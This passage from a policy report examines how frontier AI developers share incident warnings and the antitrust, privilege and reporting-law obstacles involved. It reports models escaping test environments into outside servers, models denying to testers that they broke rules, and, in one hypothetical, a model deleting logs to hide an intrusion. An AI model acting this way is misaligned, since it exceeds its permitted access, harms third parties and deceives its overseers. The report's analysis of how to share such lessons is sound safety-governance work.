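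Meserole's testimony suggests the exchange was limited. He said the Forum had taken a "fairly conservative approach" under antitrust law even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Bloomberg's sources had also said that legal uncertainty limited what the companies shared. The copying apparently continued. According to Just Security, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3.

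This is a discouraging precedent in one respect. Competitors should find it easy to share information about distillation, because it threatens all of them and the victim has little to be embarrassed about. US officials have estimated that it costs Silicon Valley's AI companies billions of dollars in profit each year. If members hesitate to share even this information, they may be slower still to admit their own failures.

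The legal risk is probably greater for distillation than for most incidents. To stop distillation, companies might have to agree on which customers to block or who gets early access to a new model, and such agreements can restrict competition. By contrast, telling a competitor that a contractor's test network is open to the internet doesn't restrict anyone's business.

### Calling a competitor directly

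An engineer who knows the right person at another company can warn them within minutes. The two can discuss evidence they only partly understand without writing a formal report, and the sender can judge how much to trust the recipient. Personal contact is probably the best channel for a warning that has to arrive within a day, like the one the UK institute needed in July.

Direct contact depends heavily on who knows whom. Six companies form 15 pairs, and ten form 45, so some pairs will probably have no working relationship. A company that relies on personal contacts may warn the two competitors it knows best and forget the others, or it may find that the right person is on holiday.

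Just Security argues that the law isn't clear enough for company lawyers to let researchers make such calls freely. Its authors helped develop a legislative proposal on the subject, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as serious. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, sounded less worried in September 2026, when he said the company had been working directly with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need an antitrust waiver to do it (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). But he apparently didn't say whether the three companies were exchanging warnings about incidents.

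### Testing each other's models

Companies can also run safety tests on one another's models instead of waiting to hear about problems. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025. According to Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm.

On 21 September 2026, Mint relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to repeat such tests. Each would get access to the other's commercial models through an API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model, and neither would keep the data it obtained. The ban on keeping data makes sense because a safety tester asks a rival's model many questions and records the answers, which is also how distillation starts. But the ban could make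 a disputed result hard to check later, unless the developer being tested keeps its own copy of the data.

A competitor is a useful tester because it knows how frontier models fail and has no commercial reason to hide a rival's faults. But it might test leniently if that rival will soon test its models in return. Publishing the results or letting an outsider choose some of the tests would reduce that temptation.

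The proposed agreement would have missed much of what went wrong in July. OpenAI attributes much of the Hugging Face attack to a research model that it had never released, running with some safeguards switched off. Testing commercial models can't reveal a bad network setting or how often a scoring system was given a model's reasoning. It can reveal bad behaviour that results from such errors, but the developer still has to find the cause.

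Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal systems could find more. In September, Anthropic promised them permanent access like that of employees, and OpenAI said it would do the same. An evaluator working at both companies could notice that both had made the same mistake, but would need permission to tell one company about the other's.

### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an organisation that could set rules for incident reports. It grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, for a standards body with US government backing, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an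 AI standards body* (2026).

By then, the plan for government backing had stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so the companies decided to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the provisionally named Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

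The most detailed account is in Chinese. According to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would do four things:

- Support outside testing of models before release.
- Set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Work out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made.
- Accredit independent auditors.

The founders had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself, which might duplicate the work of the US government's AI testing centre. They had discussed possible leaders, including former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached all of them.

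SAFA is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. US law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. Under the current plan, SAFA would have no such backing, and nobody has said how it would enforce its rules. Companies that dislike the rules might not join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and Meta's models were not expected to be among the first that SAFA assessed.

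SAFA's value for incident sharing would depend mostly on who received the reports. If they went only to SAFA's staff, other developers might learn little. A requirement that members warn each other about certain failures, with compliance checked by SAFA's auditors, could make up for the main weakness of the Forum's voluntary scheme. Published accounts of the plan do not specify which approach SAFA would take.

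In his written evidence to the June hearing, Meserole had advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating entirely new ones, because building on trusted relationships would be faster (Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Less than four months later, three of the Forum's four founders were planning a new body. Meserole was hardly neutral, but he was probably right when it comes to passing on warnings, because the Forum already has signatures from six companies, while SAFA still needs leaders, rules and members.

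### A neutral exchange

NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, proposed an alternative in August 2026, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations, and help members analyse what went wrong. It could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for others to use. According to Muncaster, no single vendor would control its findings.

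On paper, SAFE fits the incidents of summer 2026 better than the Forum's agreement does. Its reviews would cover models, monitoring, human operators, suppliers and the systems that models run in, which would clearly include Irregular's open network. A security specialist quoted by Muncaster thought reports of near misses would be the most valuable.

A bigger group also has more people who can leak a report. If each company had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the risk of a leak would be about 5% with five companies and 70% with 120. SAFE would therefore have to let its analysts see the full report and send most members only the lesson. Frontier developers would also have to trust those analysts with details of their models. NVIDIA supplies many of these developers with chips, so they would want to know who chose the analysts.

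The August proposal was only a draft, and its backers were still asking others to help write the guidelines.

### What publication can do

A public post is the only channel that reaches everyone, including SpaceXAI, Chinese developers, small companies and suppliers. It is also the only one with a documented success in summer 2026, when OpenAI's first post led Anthropic to search its logs. Because the post was public, nobody had to predict that Irregular would need the information.

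But a company writing for the public has to consider customers, journalists, lawyers and attackers. OpenAI's first post, for example, left out the June alert. A private message to other developers might have mentioned the alert sooner, though only if the people writing the message knew about it.

Publication is also voluntary, and the companies that don't publish may be the ones with the most to hide. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers.

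### How the channels compare

The ratings below are judgements, because most of these channels have little or no public record. "Independence" means independence from the companies whose failures are being discussed.

| Channel | Speed | Candour | Reach | Independence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Potentially hours, but no published times | Probably good for jailbreaks, unknown for a company's own mistakes | Six companies | Low, because members fund it | In operation |
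| Direct contact | Minutes to hours | High where people trust each other | Usually one company at a time | None | In use, with no public record of most contacts |
| Mutual testing | Weeks or months | Doesn't depend on the developer admitting a fault | Two companies so far | Moderate, because the tester is a rival | Tried in 2025; binding deal last reported under negotiation in September |
| SAFA | Unknown | Depends on its rules and penalties | Three companies at first | Low unless outsiders help run it | Planned, with no reported launch |
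| SAFE | Probably days or weeks | Depends on trust in its analysts | Potentially very wide | High if it follows its draft principles | Last reported as a draft, in August |
| Publication | A day for a first notice, weeks for details | Lowest | Everyone | None unless outsiders review it | In use |

A developer can use more than one channel for the same incident. If it finds an open test network, it can immediately call the vendor and any competitor known to use it, notify the other Forum members the same day, and publish once the vendor has closed the network. For a training error, a phone call adds little because recipients need a written description and a test they can run. The developer would do better to start with the Forum, and it can publish a public version within weeks.

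### Whether these bodies would protect the leading companies

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, objects that leading companies could use calls for stricter safety to stay ahead. They could set rules and standards for the rest of the market, according to Infocom. 李 reports that some people in the industry have the same worry about SAFA, particularly for companies that release open models. US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

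The objection is strongest against standards that are expensive to meet. If SAFA expected every developer to buy a $5 million audit, that would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 5% for one earning $100 million. The large companies could also write requirements that match what they already do, even without bad motives, because people naturally base a standard on the methods they know.

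Lehane argued for cooperation, though not in reply to Gomez, by pointing out that companies in other industries, such as airlines, have often helped one another with safety. That doesn't settle who should write the rules. A better reply to Gomez is that warnings are different from standards. A warning about a faulty test network places almost no burden on the recipient, and it may help a small company most, since it has fewer people to find the fault.

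Small companies do lose out if they don't receive the warnings. Cohere's engineers may spend weeks looking for a problem that six larger competitors already know about. Gomez's argument is a good reason to let smaller developers into the Forum's channel and to give them a say in any standards that SAFA writes. They should be able to receive urgent warnings without joining SAFA or paying for its audits, if they accept the same limits on using the information.

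## Antitrust law and other legal risks of sharing

Most of these channels involve competitors talking to one another, which worries antitrust lawyers. In the United States, sharing a technical warning about an incident is probably already legal. An agreement to slow down AI development carries far more legal risk, and the public debate of autumn 2026 often confused the two.

### How US law judges agreements between competitors

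Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that decides on its own to delay a model has made no agreement, so it doesn't break this rule.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge agreements between companies in two main ways. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, are illegal per se (in themselves). A plaintiff has to prove only that the companies made the agreement, and the companies can't defend it by showing that it did no harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

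Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If an illegal agreement cost customers $50 million, the companies could owe $150 million plus the plaintiffs' legal fees.

Developers can't count on AI's dangers to justify an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and an industry can't escape the Act by arguing that competition is dangerous. A warning about an incident is easier to defend because it hardly restricts competition.

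### A warning, a safeguard and a delay

Suppose several developers use a contractor whose "sealed" test network is open to the internet. They could respond together in three ways:

| What the developers do | How a US court would probably judge it | What would add risk |
|---|---|---|
| One warns the others about the network | Rule of reason, and very likely legal | Including prices, customers or release dates |
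| They agree that every sealed test needs an alarm for outside connections | Rule of reason, and usually legal | Choosing a safeguard that shuts out a rival, or agreeing not to go beyond it |
| They agree that nobody will release a new model until all have repeated their tests | Possibly illegal per se, as a limit on output | Making the delay longer or broader than the fault requires |

Mondaq compares incident reports to the exchange of cyber threat information, which US authorities already accept. The main danger is that a report might also contain commercial information. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that allegedly exchanged private prices and occupancy figures through shared software. An appeals court revived the case in July 2026. Using an intermediary therefore doesn't make an exchange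 safe if the intermediary passes on commercial information, which a report about a test network doesn't need to include.

Common safeguards are riskier because companies have misused safety standards before. In 1980, US makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in the electrical code. They won by four votes, and the Supreme Court later refused them immunity from the resulting antitrust claim. An AI equivalent would be a standard requiring a monitoring tool that only the largest developers own.

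An agreement to delay development is the hardest to defend under antitrust law. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see such an agreement as a limit on output, and that a safety reason would be unlikely to save it if the court found that limiting output was its only function. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause could also be the most useful safety measure.

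A warning can turn into an agreement to delay. When a developer writes that anyone running similar tests should suspend them, each recipient can still decide alone. But if the recipients reply that they will stop as long as everyone else does, their emails start to look like an agreement. A week's pause in a dangerous test is very different from a cartel, but developers are still safer sharing their findings than negotiating how each will respond.

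### What the authorities have said

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, published their statement on cybersecurity in April 2014. It covers technical information, such as the traces an attack leaves and ways to block it, but not exchanges about prices, costs or business plans. The Justice Department had taken a similar view in 2000, when it said it had no plans to challenge a scheme for electricity companies to exchange security information.

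The agencies also published broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. The guidelines had included a safe zone for most collaborations between companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, wants the agencies to restore the safe zone. That would do little for frontier developers, because the Frontier Model Forum's six members almost certainly have a much larger combined share of the market for frontier models.

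The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in 2026 but had apparently issued none by the start of December. In September, Stanley Woodward, who was in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Bloomberg story in Spanish.

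New guidance would reassure company lawyers, but it would only describe how the agencies themselves intend to enforce antitrust law. States and private plaintiffs could still sue, although courts might find the guidance persuasive.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives firmer protection to joint research. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the authorities can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. A standing programme in which developers test one another's models might qualify, but an urgent phone call between two engineers probably wouldn't. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict output.

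### Why the speed of a business review matters

A company can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently expects to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, according to Just Security, which is far too slow for an urgent warning like the one the UK institute needed in July 2026.

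Developers could avoid the delay by asking in advance about a procedure for sharing warnings. Their request could explain who will send warnings, what they will contain and how recipients may use them. A favourable letter would then give developers some reassurance about every warning that followed the procedure.

The authorities can also respond faster. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Woodward offered frontier developers a meeting in September 2026, but said that none had asked for one.

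### What the 2026 bill would allow

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would change the law. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate as S. 5105 on 23 July 2026. A Democrat and a Republican also introduced it in the House as H.R. 9914.

Under the bill, companies could exchange information and assistance about six kinds of risk without breaking antitrust law:

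1. China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or a company that one of them controls, could steal, copy or weaponise AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. AI could substantially help somebody develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
3. AI could disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to have a significant effect on security or public health.
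4. AI could substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down.
5. AI could improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
6. Somebody could gain unauthorised access to AI, either creating a substantial risk of any of the above or acting for one of the four countries.

A company would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing one of these risks, though the bill's definition allows an insubstantial part of the activity to serve another purpose. Recipients would be protected only if they used the information for security and had reasonable internal controls against other uses. If sued, the company would have to prove that it had more likely than not met the good-faith and purpose requirements. The protection for sharing would not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price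 and cost information.

Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice naming the risk and describing the restriction, but they wouldn't have to wait for approval. The department could still ask a court to stop either the restriction or the sharing if the companies failed to prove their good faith and purpose, or if the department showed that their actions would probably increase the risks overall.

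### Applying the bill to a failed test environment

Suppose a developer's model has used the contractor's open network to enter another company's server, and the developer warns its competitors. The warning fits the fourth risk best, because the model escaped the space meant to contain it and the bill expressly includes testing. A near miss should qualify too, since the bill covers the *potential* for AI to escape control. But the word "substantially" could exclude minor incidents. If a weak model reaches one harmless website, a lawyer could reasonably doubt that anyone's control over it has fallen that much.

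The warning is easy to defend as long as it is about the network. If the engineers also compare what the contractor charges them, the bill won't protect that part of the conversation. Its protection for sharing also wouldn't cover an agreement to stop using the contractor, because that could be a boycott, though each developer could still decide to leave on its own. An agreement to suspend all hacking tests until the contractor has closed the network would count as a limit on testing, so the developers would need to notify the Justice Department first. In an emergency, it would be quicker for each developer to stop alone.

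The bill could also cover some mistakes in training, which the 2015 cybersecurity law probably doesn't cover. For example, a penalty that teaches a model to hide its shortcuts makes the model harder to monitor, so a warning about it could fall under the fourth risk. But neither the bill nor the 2015 law would cover a warning about a helpline chatbot that gives harmful advice to people with eating disorders.

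The bill's biggest gap is that it deals only with antitrust. Unlike the 2015 law, it has no provision to preserve legal privilege or trade secrets when companies share information. A company might also have to go through a long lawsuit before a court accepted its defence.

### The bill's status in December 2026

The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026, and reports differ on how close it had come. Gold (2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but the article's headline, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, describes only an attempt. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, Bloomberg cited one unnamed person as saying that the Schiff-Banks proposal had gone into the defence bill.

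Even if both reports are right about a Senate draft, the final bill may differ. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had got only as far as the armed services committee. In late November, lawmakers still hoped to finish by the end of the year, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Negotiators were still working on the text in early December, so it was not yet settled whether the exemption would be included. If Congress doesn't pass the exemption before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

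### Who wants protection, and for what

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." The argument that followed covered both sharing and slowing down:

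| Person or publication | Position | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Some coordination needs a waiver or government mediation | Slowing down, but also safety talks |
| Just Security | Congress should protect both, because guidance can't stop private lawsuits | Both |
| Chris Lehane, OpenAI | Current safety talks with competitors need no waiver | Sharing and other safety work |
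| Lina Khan, former FTC chair | Existing laws are enough, and AI has no exemption from them | Unsafe products in general |
| Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division | Legitimate safety work is already legal | Sharing and other safety work |
| Andrew Ferguson, FTC chair | An exemption combined with regulation would protect the leading companies | Slowing down |

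Ferguson and Amodei disagree less about warnings than the headlines suggest. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson made his "moat-digging" remark about companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption so that they could agree to limit development. That objection has little force against a simple warning. Amodei was also discussing the pace of development when he argued that some kinds of coordination needed government support.

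Just Security argues for protecting sharing as well, partly because developers' employees say off the record that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason for not collaborating more. Woodward's unanswered invitation is some evidence against this, because at least one developer would probably have asked for a meeting if antitrust law were the main obstacle to warnings. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. This suggests that permission to slow down matters more to them than protection for sharing. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

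Just Security is right about private lawsuits, however. Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself but argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous." Their argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

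*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver. In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The lawsuit will probably make the companies' lawyers more careful about anything their engineers send to a competitor, even though it isn't about incident reports.

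Informal encouragement from the government offers little protection from antitrust liability. On 29 September, several technology companies signed a White House accord, agreeing to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In a 1940 price-fixing case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme. The Supreme Court restored their convictions because the officials had no power to exempt them from antitrust law.

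Antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance, including prompt business review letters. Their view seems right for incident sharing, because an updated version of the 2014 statement could remove most of the doubt about technical warnings without waiting for Congress. Guidance can't do the same for agreed delays, because a court might find them illegal per se even if the agencies disagreed. Congress could also pass the bill's protection for sharing without its protection for delays, which would answer most of Ferguson's objection.

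### When an incident report becomes evidence

An antitrust exemption wouldn't stop the victim of an incident from using the developer's own report against it. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and from third parties, so the victim's lawyer could seek the report from any competitor that received it.

Developers who receive warnings also take a legal risk. If a developer ignores a warning and its model then breaks into a hospital's network, the warning is evidence that the developer knew of the danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer not to receive warnings, but that would be a bad reason to stay out of a sharing scheme, since refusing warnings could also look reckless in court.

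Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, and a company usually loses it by showing the privileged document to a competitor. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a court ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report even though the bank's lawyers had overseen the work. The court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. A developer can reduce its legal risk by sharing a factual notice that it would be willing to see in court and keeping its lawyers' analysis separate.

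### The Patient Safety Act as a model

US hospitals faced the same problem, because an honest analysis of a medical error could help a patient sue. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send such analyses to a patient safety organisation, a government-listed outside body that compares cases from many hospitals and sends back advice. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain the analyses or use them in court, and the government can fine people who disclose them improperly. The Act also bars hospitals from punishing staff for reporting to the organisation.

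The privilege has limits. Patients can still get their own medical records and question the staff involved. The Act also doesn't protect records that a hospital keeps for other purposes. Kentucky's supreme court in 2014 and Florida's in 2017 decided that hospitals couldn't use the Act to withhold incident records that state law required. In a criminal case, a judge can allow the use of a protected document that contains important evidence of a crime if the evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

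In 2019 the US health department's inspector general found that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and 80% of those hospitals said the organisation's feedback had helped prevent future events. This is encouraging, but it is the hospitals' own opinion, not a measurement of how many patients avoided harm.

An AI version of this privilege could protect the analysis that a developer sends to an intermediary, but not its logs, test settings or legally required reports. If Hugging Face had sued, for instance, it could still have obtained records of what OpenAI's models did on its servers. But it might not have obtained a candid analysis of why OpenAI's staff let the June run continue, which could have been the best evidence of negligence. Lawmakers would have to decide whether better warnings for everyone else justified that loss of evidence. If courts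 followed those in Kentucky and Florida, each new reporting law would also shrink the privilege.

### Investors and trade secrets

Four of the Forum's members, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, have been listed for years. A listed US company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule covers threats to the company's own systems and data, so an attack by the company's model on somebody else's server may not trigger it.

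A serious private warning could affect a company's share price, and an employee of the recipient who traded on it could face an insider trading case. A sharing agreement should therefore forbid such trading. A company could also face a fraud claim if it told investors that a safeguard worked while telling competitors that it had failed.

Information remains a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Sharing it under a confidentiality agreement usually preserves the protection, but publishing it doesn't. A competitor that shares information may also later accuse the recipient of copying a training method that the recipient's own researchers invented. To reduce this risk, the recipient could let only a small safety team read the reports. This works for a report about a bad network setting, but a warning about a training error has to reach the people who design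 the training.

### Competition law in Europe

A US exemption would not protect developers from EU competition law. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes, in a discussion of pricing algorithms, that European authorities can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. ICLE describes an EU exemption for joint research between competitors with up to 25% of the market, but the largest AI developers may exceed that share.

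A case about diesel cars gives a better idea of what Europe allows. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission had no concerns about other parts of their technical cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. By the same reasoning, AI developers could probably warn one another about an open test network and agree on a minimum safeguard, but they couldn't agree not to exceed it.

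## Reporting to governments and getting the lessons back

Developers have to report the worst incidents to a government, but the authority that receives a report seldom has to tell anyone else. A developer can therefore obey the law without its competitors learning anything from the incident.

In September 2026 the United States still had no federal law requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to a statement from California's governor in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the EU, the AI Act requires companies to report such incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out the details.

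### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers and members of the public can already file reports in confidence through a state portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. (Cal OES is the governor's Office of Emergency Services.)

New York's governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that finalised the wording of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the Act's definitions close to California's but kept a much shorter reporting deadline, which the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives as 72 hours. The Future of Life Institute has summarised the reporting rules in the European Code.

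| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", listed below | Almost the same four | A "serious incident" leading to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
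| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | "Without undue delay" under the Act, 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | Cal OES, or another suitable authority for 24-hour notices | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
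| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Probably similar, since the final act largely follows California's wording | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What other developers get | An anonymised annual summary, written for the legislature and governor, from 2027 | Annual reports from 2028 | Nothing routine |

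California's four kinds of incident are:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
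4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) rightly calls this a high bar. If a foreign government stole a developer's best model and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report it. Also, although every frontier developer must report, the state can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million.

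### One intrusion under three laws

Suppose a model under test gets into an outside company's server and reads a few hundred records, but nobody is injured. The developer discovers this on 1 March 2027, when all three laws will be in force. The most serious case Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 was much like this.

California law probably doesn't require a report. Without an injury or enormous damage, only the fourth kind of incident, which involves deception, could apply, and a model that used an open route to the internet has deceived nobody. If the model also deleted logs to hide what it had done, the developer's lawyers would have to judge whether the episode demonstrates a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, which the law gives no way to measure. They could also claim that the test was designed to provoke such behaviour, though a hacking test is meant to provoke hacking, not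 deception of the people running it.

If a report is due, the deadline is 16 March. But suppose the developer doesn't find the deleted logs until 20 March. The 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", and it isn't clear whether that means noticing the intrusion or learning the fact that makes it reportable. On the second reading, the developer has until 4 April.

The answer is likely to be the same in New York, with a deadline of 4 March. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have been more likely to cover the intrusion. The amendment removed two kinds of incident, models acting without a user's request and critical failures of technical controls, which had counted if they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

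A report is more likely to be required in the EU, though the legal basis is weak. The Act's definition doesn't mention computer intrusions, but if the records contain personal data about people in the EU, reading them might breach laws that protect a fundamental right. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report a breach of fundamental rights, so the deadline is either 6 March or 16 March. A cautious company would use the earlier date. Meta has not signed the Code, so it would only have to report "without undue delay".

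The AI Act also may not cover the test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* notes. Lawyers were still disputing the point in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The exemption would be harder to claim if the model was already on sale.

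California may soon close its gap. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, asked for a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like those developers had recently reported. In November an expert panel recommended wider reporting and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These are only recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December.

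In August, OpenAI also called for a change, asking California to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That describes the hypothetical intrusion almost exactly, but a duty to monitor for such conduct would not by itself require developers to report it.

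### Why the lessons don't come back

Under SB 53, Cal OES must review developers' reports. It may then pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but other developers are not among the listed recipients.

Competitors would have to wait for the annual summary. If a developer discovers a reportable incident on 10 January 2027 and files on 25 January, just after the first summary, the case may not appear in a summary until January 2028. By contrast, in July 2026 Anthropic started searching its logs two days after OpenAI's public post.

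The summary will also lack detail, because it must be anonymised and aggregated and must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. These limits could exclude what engineers elsewhere need to know, such as which setting was wrong or which test was faulty. Because the definition is so narrow, the first summary could come out after the year of the Hugging Face breach without mentioning it.

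Even the full reports might lack the details an engineer would want. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. New York will require the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither form has a field for the cause or for a test that others could run.

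The EU's Code requires much more. A report must include the chain of events, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause. The company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This information is close to what other developers need, but the AI Office has no duty to share any of it with them.

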